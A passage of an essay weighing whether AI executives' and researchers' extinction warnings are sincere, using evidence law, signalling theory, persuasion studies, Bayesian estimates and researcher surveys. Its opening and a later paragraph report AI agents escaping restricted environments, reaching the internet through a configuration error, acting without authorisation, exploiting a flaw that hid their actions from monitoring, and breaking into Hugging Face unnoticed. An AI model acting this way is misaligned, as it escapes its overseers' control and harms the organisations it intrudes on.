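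OpenAI had strong reasons to pause training, whatever its executives thought about extinction. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and that the agents found software flaws that let them escape. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any company in that position would worry about lawsuits and its reputation, and would want to secure its computers.

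Outsiders could confirm some of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

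Anthropic's delay is harder to explain away. On 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

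The delay had some ordinary benefits too. Amodei said it was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. A company unconcerned about extinction risk would also want to guard those. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues during the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 10% that Monday, after dipping below the offer price the week before, so investors did not obviously punish the company for the delay, though a single day's price has many causes. Outsiders also have to take Amodei's word that training would otherwise have begun in November.

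He recommends that a laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, but Anthropic will wait only 14. Someone who believes the competition defence would behave this way, accepting a short delay alone and asking for a longer one that binds everyone. Global News attributes the gap to pressure from investors. Both explanations can be true, because investors are part of the reason a laboratory has to keep up with its competitors.

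By this time Amodei was asking for legislation as well as coordination. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, limits on the speed of self-improvement and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued. A chief executive who wanted only to spare his company legal trouble would probably not have asked for either.

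Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises it. They want the industry to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to require proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, and has decided to publish its own figures even though they are commercially sensitive. The company said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

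OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These statements resemble the promise that Anthropic dropped in February but are vaguer. In each case the company itself decides whether the condition has been met, and it has strong commercial reasons to decide that it hasn't.

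### Yudkowsky and Soares on the executives' motives

Newport's question matters for deciding how far to trust Amodei or Altman, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to the common habit of using it to judge whether AI is dangerous. Both have long campaigned against the race to superintelligence, and they wrote *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* for readers of their book on the subject. They argue that an executive may be talking about danger to promote his product, or to look responsible to worried researchers and lawmakers, but neither motive is evidence of how a superintelligent machine would behave. To judge the danger, they say, people have to examine the technology, for example by asking whether anyone can make an AI that stays friendly after it surpasses human intelligence.

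They have no wish to protect the executives. They say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and that they advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger models. They agree with Newport that the laboratories should not be racing. But they think the executives more often play down the danger. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By their account, he left out that threat when he addressed Congress in 2023 and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and jobs. An executive who used extinction as a sales pitch would have had little reason to omit it before a national audience.

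Yudkowsky and Soares do not quite follow their own rule. They tell readers to argue about AI and not about "the people standing nearby", but they also cite Hinton, Bengio, whistleblowers and hundreds of nervous researchers as a reason to take the danger seriously. They can reasonably say that such people give us grounds to look into the arguments, even if we must judge the danger by the arguments alone. But if Hinton's alarm carries weight because he has no company to promote, then a speaker's interests do affect how much weight a warning deserves, at least for someone who can't assess the technology directly.

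## How much a warning against the speaker's interest should count

Jurors, much like people who can't assess AI directly, have to decide how far to believe claims about things they didn't see, made by people who may have reasons to lie. In some such cases, the law of evidence has long treated statements as more believable when they hurt the person making them.

### Why courts trust damaging statements

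American federal courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. The main objection is that nobody can cross-examine the speaker, but the courts make an exception for a statement against interest when the speaker can't testify. Under the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a statement qualifies when a reasonable person in the speaker's position would have made it only if they believed it, because it threatened their money or property, weakened a legal claim of theirs, or exposed them to a lawsuit or prosecution.

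A report by the New Jersey Courts quotes the federal drafters' assumption that people don't say damaging things about themselves "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true". A man who tells a friend that he owes his neighbour $5,000 has probably borrowed the money.

A warning about extinction is not much like that debt, because the debtor remembers borrowing, whereas nobody has seen AI wipe out humanity. *Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013) lists perception, memory and narration, in an introductory note, as the factors to consider in weighing testimony. A statement that hurts the speaker gives us a reason to think he is narrating honestly. It gives us much less reason to think he perceived the matter correctly, although people may check their facts more carefully before saying something that could hurt them.

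Courts have also dealt with statements that only partly hurt the speaker. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1994, a driver caught with 19 kilograms of cocaine in Georgia admitted that he was transporting it and said that it belonged to a man named Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only the parts of such a confession that harm the speaker, since a liar can make a false claim more convincing by mixing it with a damaging truth. An AI executive's warning often has the same structure. He admits that his company's models might escape its control, which hurts the company a little, and then adds that his competitors are less careful. The second claim doesn't hurt his company, and the admission gives us no reason to believe it.

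In some criminal cases, judges also look for circumstances that corroborate a statement against the speaker's interest. In a note on a proposed amendment, the Evidence Rules Committee said judges must not treat the statement's incriminating nature as corroboration, because they have already counted it once. Hinton's warning reflects badly on his life's work, which is a reason to think he means it. People can easily make the mistake of counting that fact again as a reason to think he is right.

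### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists judge a message by asking whether someone who didn't believe it would have sent it too. They call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't in itself leave the sender worse off. Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk* that such a message can still be informative, depending on what the speaker wants the listener to think.

In their example, a company called Rayco has to give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only she knows how able she is. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she will tell the truth, and Rayco can believe her even though she could lie without penalty. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim to be able, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

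If the marketing reading is correct, an AI executive is like Sally in the second case, because he wants people to think AI is dangerously powerful whether or not he thinks so himself. But extinction would kill him and his family too, so he may want the public to be afraid only when there is something to fear. He is then like Sally in the first case, and his warning is informative even though he loses nothing by giving it. Or he might prefer the public to stay calm whatever the truth. A warning would then go against his interest, and he would presumably give it only if something like conscience outweighed the loss. We need to know what the executive gains from alarm before we can apply the theory of cheap talk, so the theory can't settle the dispute about marketing.

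Farrell and Rabin also describe a case in between, based on a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Sally wants Rayco to think she is somewhat abler than she is, but not so much abler that she gets a job she can't do. Rayco can learn roughly how able she is, but the more she wants to exaggerate, the less precise this information is. Many AI executives may be in this position. They might like the public to be a little more impressed and worried than the evidence justifies, but not so worried that it shuts their companies down. If so, we can infer from their warnings that they don't think the danger is trivial, but we shouldn't read much into whether one says 10% or 25%.

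A costly signal can convey information that words alone can't. In the economist Michael Spence's work of the 1970s, employers can judge an applicant's ability from her education even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier. Suppose Sally would put in up to two units of effort to get a better-paid job, and she can get it only by passing a hard course. The course takes one unit of effort if she is able and three if she isn't. She will take it only if she is able, so the employer can trust the certificate as evidence of her ability.

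The signal works because it is harder for one kind of applicant to send than for the other. The same is true when an AI researcher gives up equity. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe within ten years has less use for shares that will pay for his retirement, and he may find it unbearable to keep earning them. A colleague who thinks the danger is imaginary would get nothing in return for giving up the same shares. The sacrifice is therefore good evidence of what the researcher believes, although it hurts him less than the dollar value suggests.

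### What the persuasion experiments found

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether people give more credit to a speaker who argues against his own interest. Participants read an argument about how much power courts and prosecutors should have, and were told that it came from either a prosecutor or a criminal. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for tougher ones. A textbook chapter in the Rozenberg Quarterly cites the experiment to show that people trust speakers who seem to have nothing to gain.

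*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a later experiment, by Wood, Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, that separated two reasons for distrust. The researchers told participants about a river that was being polluted by a town's main industry. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. Participants then read part of a campaign speech by a lawyer who was running for mayor and wanted immediate changes. Some participants learned whether he had worked with industrial or environmental interests, while others learned whether his audience consisted of company workers or of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

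When the lawyer told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere, and he persuaded fewer of them than when he said the same thing to company workers. Wood uses the term "reporting bias" for this suspicion that a speaker is unwilling to say what he really thinks. When the lawyer had a background in environmental work, participants thought he was sincere but still found him less persuasive, because they suspected that his past had distorted his view of the facts, which Wood calls a "knowledge bias".

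Critics of AI executives mostly suspect a reporting bias. Knowledge bias is a better objection to the safety researchers, many of whom chose the work because they already feared AI. Evan Hubinger, for example, may sincerely believe his warnings about extinction and still have a knowledge bias, like the environmental lawyer. Resigning would show that such a person is honest, but it wouldn't rule out a knowledge bias.

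The effect is not completely reliable. Wood lists at least two experiments, from 1968 and 1975, in which the predicted results did not all appear, and she suspects that earlier researchers did not always make participants expect the speaker to take the other side. That matters for AI because people disagree about whether warnings serve an executive's interests. A warning will seem surprisingly candid to a listener who thinks fear lowers sales, but one who has read that fear raises sales will take it as a sales pitch.

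These experiments also measured only whom people believed. They didn't test whether the lawyer was right about the river, and the researchers had described the issue so that participants would start out neutral. So people may trust a speaker who seems to be speaking against their own interest even when they shouldn't.

A marketer can exploit that trust. The psychologist Robert Cialdini describes how a waiter called Vincent served large parties. When the first guest ordered, Vincent frowned, looked over his shoulder for the manager and confided that the dish was not so good that night. He then suggested two others that were slightly cheaper. The guests concluded that he was on their side, let him choose the wine, and tipped him well. He gave up a dollar or two on the first order and earned several times that by the end of the meal.

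In *Building trust in a counterinsurgency context*, Combs, Garris and colleagues tested whether, in politics, people trust someone more for seeming to act against his own interest. People did so in two American experiments and then in one in Saudi Arabia, and he also gained political support. The paper recommends the technique to soldiers. Advertisers have an easier method, which is to hide their interest. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan reports that agencies pay writers to pose as delighted customers online, with deliberate typing errors so that they look like ordinary people.

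Vincent's trick depended on earning the money back from the same table. An AI executive can do something similar by admitting that AI is dangerous and then asking the same audience to trust his company as the careful one. Most employees who give up their equity have nothing to sell afterward, though a few get a book contract or a new laboratory.

### The same evidence in numbers

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a warning should change our minds. We start with the odds that a claim is true and multiply them by a ratio:

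odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. We first test the claim that the speaker believes AI is very dangerous, starting from odds of 1 to 1. Suppose a chief executive who believes this would warn the public with probability 0.6, and one who doesn't would do so with probability 0.3, perhaps for publicity or to win favourable rules. His warning is then twice as likely if he believes it, so the odds become 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

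An employee who gives up equity provides stronger evidence. Suppose that 20% of employees who believe in the danger would do it, but only 1% of those who don't, perhaps after a quarrel with a manager. Believers are then 20 times as likely to do it, so the probability that she believes in the danger rises from 50% to 95%. The table also shows what we should conclude if neither of them acts.

| What the person does | Probability if a believer | Probability if not | Ratio | Resulting chance of belief |
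|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive warns | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 67% |
| Chief executive says nothing | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 36% |
| Employee gives up equity | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 95% |
| Employee keeps equity | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 45% |

The last row shows that, on these numbers, most employees who believe the warnings stay, so the fact that an employee keeps her shares should hardly change our opinion of what she believes.

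The dispute about marketing is mostly about the 0.3 in the first row. If unworried executives would warn just as often as worried ones, the ratio is 1 and their warnings are no evidence of what they believe. The legally required warning in Anthropic's prospectus is probably close to this case.

The second claim is that the danger really is large. Suppose we give this a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, before we hear from the builders, and then learn for certain that one builder believes it. How much this should change our estimate depends on how much more likely he is to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false. If he is only 1.6 times as likely, the odds become 1.6 to 9, and the probability rises to about 15%.

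We see only what the speaker does, so we have to combine the two steps. Suppose that 75% of people in the speaker's position would believe in a large danger if there were one, and 47% would believe in one even if there were not. These figures give the ratio of 1.6 and fit the even odds of the first step. If the size of the danger affects what people do only through what they believe, the executive's warning raises our estimate from 10% to just under 12%, and the employee's sacrifice raises it from 10% to just under 15%. Her sacrifice almost proves that she is sincere, but it raises our estimate only about three percentage points more than his warning does.

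Anyone who trusts the builders' judgement enough to use a ratio above 1.6 needs evidence that builders are good at predicting what future systems will do, rather than more proof that they are honest. If belief were ten times more likely when the danger is large, one sincere builder would raise our estimate from 10% to 53%. A ratio that high would be hard to defend when people as knowledgeable as LeCun and Sutton disagree with Hinton and Bengio. The DNA researchers who called for a pause in 1974 were sincere too, and the danger turned out to be negligible.

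### Why 350 signatures are not 350 pieces of evidence

Bayes' rule gives absurd results if we apply it separately to every name on the extinction statement. Suppose each sincere signatory multiplies the odds by 1.6. Ten of them would raise a 10% estimate to 92%, and the full list of more than 350 would leave almost no room for doubt. We can multiply the ratios only if, given the true size of the danger, one person's belief makes another's no more likely. If ten people read the same thermometer, we have only one measurement of the temperature, and all ten readings are wrong if the thermometer is broken.

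The signatories shared many influences. Krueger had learned from both Hinton and Bengio, many of the others had read the same arguments, and all of them had just watched ChatGPT do things few people expected. If ten signatories relied on only two separate lines of reasoning, their combined evidence would raise our 10% to about 22%.

The organisers also deliberately made the signatures depend on one another by showing the people they recruited who else was worried. This is a sensible way to help people who are afraid to speak, but it makes the later names less informative. A junior researcher who signs after Hinton may be revealing a fear he already had, or he may just trust Hinton, in which case his signature adds no evidence beyond Hinton's.

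The list on the website also leaves out people who refused to sign, such as Brena, and people the organisers apparently never asked, such as Sutton. To use the signatures as a poll, we would need to know how many people declined an invitation. We would also have to allow for people like Schneier, who signed without believing that AI threatens humanity with extinction.

The list still shows that the concern is not confined to a few eccentrics, which people could reasonably have doubted in early 2023. Someone who became worried for unusual reasons or before the others, as Krueger says he did, also adds more evidence than someone who joined in May.

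### What the builders said earlier, in private and after they left

Nobody can measure how likely an executive would be to warn about AI if he weren't worried, but we can look at his record. It helps to know whether he gave the same warning before he had a product, whether he repeats it in private, whether he keeps giving it after he leaves the company, and what he has lost by giving it.

Some heads of AI laboratories were worried about AI long before they had anything to sell. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in an interview on the web forum LessWrong that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. In 2014 Musk said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Altman published his warning about superhuman machine intelligence in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, and in a follow-up post he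 asked governments to regulate the technology.

Fears this old can't have been invented to sell chatbots, but self-interest is still possible, because a laboratory needs investors or donors before it needs customers. DeepMind was already a company when Legg gave his interview, and one of its early backers, Jaan Tallinn, was also afraid of AI. Altman was soon looking for people to fund a safer alternative to Google. The pioneers Hinton and Bengio do worse on this test, since they became famous for their warnings only after ChatGPT appeared. But they had no chatbot to sell then either, so the late date is a reason to ask what changed their minds rather than to suspect marketing.

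Private statements are harder to find, and the best collection comes from Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. People don't usually wonder whether they can stop something unless they think there is a case for stopping it, so the email is consistent with the blog post he had published three months earlier.

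Musk, however, was rich and known to fear AI, and Altman wanted his help. In his complaint, Musk accused Altman of preying on his concern about existential danger to win his support. This is the charge of disguised marketing, with Musk as the customer. Altman's email can't rule it out, because a private message to a potential donor can still be a sales pitch.

A more useful email is one that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, sent to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman in January 2016 about an essay on whether AI research should be open. He took seriously the worry that someone unscrupulous could use published work to build an unsafe AI that improved very rapidly. He therefore thought OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to its goal, although sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed. Sutskever was writing to colleagues already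 committed to OpenAI, so he had little reason to pretend to be worried.

The same email shows that OpenAI's leaders did not tell the public everything. They presented the laboratory as open, partly to attract staff, while privately expecting to make it less open. OpenAI did therefore shape a public message for recruits, but that message was about openness. What Sutskever said privately about the danger of AI matched the statement he later signed in public.

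Other papers from the case show that the founders had mixed motives. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they feared a company structure that could make him a dictator over advanced AI. They were negotiating with him over control at the time, so the fear was also a bargaining point. In a private journal that year, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He may have been both frightened and greedy, and the journal question is not evidence that he thought the danger was invented.

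Both sides in a lawsuit choose the documents that help them, so these papers are not a fair sample. But Musk had every reason to look for an email in which Altman admitted that the danger was just a story for donors, and his lawyers could use the court process to get documents that no journalist could demand. The well-known emails contain no such admission, which counts somewhat in Altman's favour. We have no comparable collection from Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

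The best test for people who have changed jobs is whether they kept warning about AI after they left. Musk no longer benefited from OpenAI's success after he left its board in 2018, but he kept warning about AI for five years before he founded xAI. Hinton has kept warning for more than three years since leaving Google. In 2025, a year after he left OpenAI, Kokotajlo helped write a detailed scenario in which AI may kill everyone. None of them was promoting a former employer. Still, people who leave can acquire a new interest in raising alarm. Kokotajlo runs a nonprofit that forecasts AI's development, and Hinton's advocacy now has a funder. When Amodei left OpenAI, he founded a company whose reputation depends on taking the danger seriously, so his continued warnings are weaker evidence than Hinton's. It is too soon to apply the test to Jacob Coxon.

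Departing employees have the strongest record of putting their own money at risk. Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, but his sacrifice still counts because he expected to lose it, which shows that he believed his warning. The weight of a sacrifice also depends on how rich the person already is, since an employee who has sold several million dollars' worth of shares can afford a loss that would ruin a newer colleague. Hinton gave up so little money that his credibility rests much more on his lack of a motive to lie than on any sacrifice.

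The laboratory heads have the most to lose, and their sacrifices have mostly been delays, such as Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model. None of the three who signed the extinction statement has resigned over the danger. If chief executives resemble the employees in the table, their staying is only slight evidence against their sincerity.

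## Sincere but exaggerated: whether a panic can begin among experts

Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $1.7 million is good evidence that he was afraid of what OpenAI was building, but he may still have overestimated the danger. Both sides tend to overlook this possibility. Critics who call the warnings marketing look for a profit motive, while defenders often assume without noticing that a sincere warning must be correct.

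Threat inflation doesn't require lying, and the alarm that DNA researchers raised in 1974 suggests that scientists can honestly overestimate the danger of their own work. Builders rarely raise an alarm about their own product, but that doesn't make the alarm proportionate.

### How honest builders might overstate the danger

AI laboratories may recruit people who were already afraid of AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and a company with that history attracts applicants who share the worry. When its employees say that AI could kill everyone, some of them may be repeating a belief they held before they were hired.

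Jacob Coxon, who worked for both companies, described a difference of this kind when he resigned. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood". The two companies build similar models, so if he is right, knowledge of the technology can't explain the whole difference. Some of it must come from who joins each company and what they hear there. But this is his impression and is not based on a count of employees' views.

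Surveys can produce alarming numbers because of who answers them. Before a public event at Harvard on AI's existential risk, the organisers asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50%, whereas AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap. But the organisers also worded the question slightly differently and asked it more than two years later, after AI had improved a great deal.

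In the autumn of 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former AI laboratory employees. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to take part, and that safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

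Status may also distort people's judgement. A researcher who says her work could decide whether humanity survives implies that hardly any job matters more, and she can enjoy that thought without wanting to sell anything. But she could get the same satisfaction from expecting to cure cancer. Status can also make people dismiss the danger. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that some people refuse to believe in a machine better than people at everything because it threatens their sense of self-worth. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger among AI's builders.

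Fear can also spread inside a small community. Coxon wrote that executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, but that he heard the same people express fear privately. Such a confession is persuasive because it doesn't look like a sales pitch. But the executive may have caught the fear from a colleague, who caught it from someone else, with each counting the others as independent support. True beliefs also spread this way, as when doctors hear about a new disease from other doctors, so the way a fear spreads doesn't show that it is unfounded.

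### The pressure to play the danger down

These mechanisms would all make builders too afraid. But for most of his career Bengio was not afraid, because AI seemed so far off that its dangers looked like a problem for later generations. "We thought AI would happen in decades or centuries," he said in a TED talk, "but it might be just in a few years."

His old forecast was an honest mistake, but it was convenient, because a scientist who thinks human-level AI is a century off doesn't have to ask whether he should be working on it. His view wasn't unusual. In 2009 the AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. Yampolskiy quotes the panel's conclusion, which expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control.

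Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks conflicts of interest explain some of this calm. Researchers' funding, reputations and stock options depend on developing AI without restrictions, and he compares them to the tobacco companies that said cigarettes were safe. His best evidence is an anecdote about a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI. When it appeared, senior researchers contacted its authors because they worried about its effect on funding for the field.

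He pushes the argument too far when he calls sceptics "deniers" of a scientific consensus. He means the consensus of the AI safety community, which people mostly join because they are worried. He also argues, against sceptical researchers, that expertise in building AI isn't expertise in making it safe, but this would apply to Hinton as well.

A person can have both biases at different times. Bengio may have been too calm before 2023 because he liked his work, and may be too worried now because he spends his time with worried people. We can't correct for this by averaging his earlier and later views, because nobody knows how large either error is.

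### What the wider profession thinks

Most AI researchers don't work at a leading laboratory and have never signed a famous letter. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam sorted most of the answers by hand. Only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who complained about hype. The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

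Karanam calls the result a corrective to the media's interest in extinction, but her categories split the fear of uncontrolled AI into several parts. Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, 2.0% advanced AI and 1.0% disempowerment. These bring the total to about 10% at most, since one answer could count under more than one category. Nearly a quarter of the respondents worried about how people would use or misuse AI, but few said what kind of misuse they meant. A researcher who wrote only "the wrong hands" may have been thinking of students cheating on exams or of people engineering viruses.

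AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gets very different figures. For its latest survey, it emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues and asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was about 18%. Of those who answered, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

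Only about one in ten of the researchers responded, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. Still, of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question, about 760 gave 10% or more. That is just under 4% of everyone AI Impacts emailed, so even if no one who ignored the email was worried, hundreds of published researchers took the danger seriously. The true share is probably much higher than 4%, but we can't tell from the survey how much. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few people from the leading laboratories, because those companies now publish less.

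Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in an earlier round of the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought many of the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. Dietterich has a point about wording, at least on timing. The researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they expected the automation of every *occupation* only by 2098. If a change of wording can move an answer by 56 years, the probabilities they gave for extinction deserve similar caution.

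The survey may also attract people with high expectations of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mentions that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers don't necessarily give low estimates of danger, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful has more to hope for and more to fear.

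### Why 3% and 10% do not contradict each other

If 100 researchers all thought there was a 10% chance that AI eventually wipes out or permanently disempowers humanity, and were all certain that deepfakes would damage elections next year, every one of them might name deepfakes when asked what worries them most. Existential risk would then score 0% on the UCL team's question, while the median on AI Impacts' question would be 10%, even though the researchers held the same views in both surveys.

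An open question shows what people already have in mind, usually something close and likely, so it will miss unlikely disasters that they take seriously. A probability question requires people to put a number on a possibility even if they had never thought about it before, and their answers can make a passing thought look like a settled forecast.

AI Impacts also asked how much concern various dangers deserved over the next thirty years. The dangers came out in roughly the same order as in the UCL survey, although the categories don't match exactly.

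| Danger | Mentioned it as their main worry (UCL) | Thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern (AI Impacts) |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 8.8% | 83% |
| Use by malicious or dangerous groups | 10.6% | About 70% |
| Inequality | 3.8% | About 70% |
| Powerful AI with the wrong goals | 4.0% (alignment and control) | 46% |
| AI that causes a catastrophe | 3.4% (existential risk) | 43% |

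In October 2026 the technology site Cybernews put both kinds of question to a smaller group of 103 AI researchers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, the most common answer. More than four in ten still gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. They answered a month after Coxon's post, so the publicity may have raised the second figure.

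Campaigners can also exaggerate a survey's results without meaning to. In November 2026 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the researchers' median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He didn't mention that the survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. Journalists do this too. Evan Hubinger's estimate was for the next decade, but the summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) said "this decade", which ends several years sooner.

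The time limit matters for the builders as well. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone *within ten years* was not an unreasonable estimate. His claim is much stronger than the survey's similar-sounding median, because the researchers had no deadline and could count disempowerment. The typical respondent didn't expect machines to outdo people at every task until 2042. On this evidence, Hinton and Hubinger are more worried than their profession was at the end of 2024. Nobody has measured well whether the profession has caught up since.

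Hinton also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Axios explains that inside an AI lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If an aircraft manufacturer gave the same number, listeners would expect it to be based on test flights and failure rates. So a builder can exaggerate the *precision* of a warning even if the danger turns out to be as large as he says.

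Forecasters from outside the field offer another check on whether the experts are too worried. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median estimates of 62% for the experts and 70% for the superforecasters. If working on AI made people too afraid of it, we would expect the experts' estimate to be the higher one. But an event of that size is far less severe than extinction, and in the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, well below the experts' figure.

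### Four researchers who think extinction is very unlikely

Some of the clearest dissent came from people who worked near Bengio. Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar are members of Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. In 2023 they replied to the extinction statement with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. If fear spread simply by contact, Mila should have been one of the first places it reached.

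*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, begins with biology. They reject the idea that intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, and point out that the spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction of animals cleverer than plants. One species usually destroys another by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI does none of these yet, they argue, and it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent machine would have good reason to keep us alive.

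They accept that this would change if machines ran the whole economy, from the mines to the data centres. But they think that is a long way off, partly because robots improve more slowly than software. They also think each step towards it would give people a "checkpoint" at which to intervene.

They also compare the argument for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, which holds that hell is so terrible that even a tiny chance of it should rule a person's life. The comparison works only if the chance of extinction is tiny, because guarding against a larger risk is ordinary prudence. People routinely insure themselves against disasters with a 1% chance, for example. The four suspect that most AI researchers privately think extinction is remote, since those researchers don't want AI research to stop. But in the AI Impacts survey, half of the respondents gave the broader outcome at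 least a 10% chance, while about 34% wanted AI to develop faster and about 34% wanted it to develop slower.

The argument about checkpoints is stronger because it identifies something outsiders can watch. But checkpoints protect people only if someone notices in time. In July 2026, according to insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without the knowledge of the researchers testing them.

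Richards and colleagues want some research on the danger to continue, and object mainly to ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told TVW that the greatest danger is a few companies capturing AI, because AI will control what information people receive. Agüera y Arcas's employer had commercial reasons to prefer calm, as did LeCun's in 2023, but we know of no comparable reason for the three Mila professors.

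### A loud alarm and a calm public

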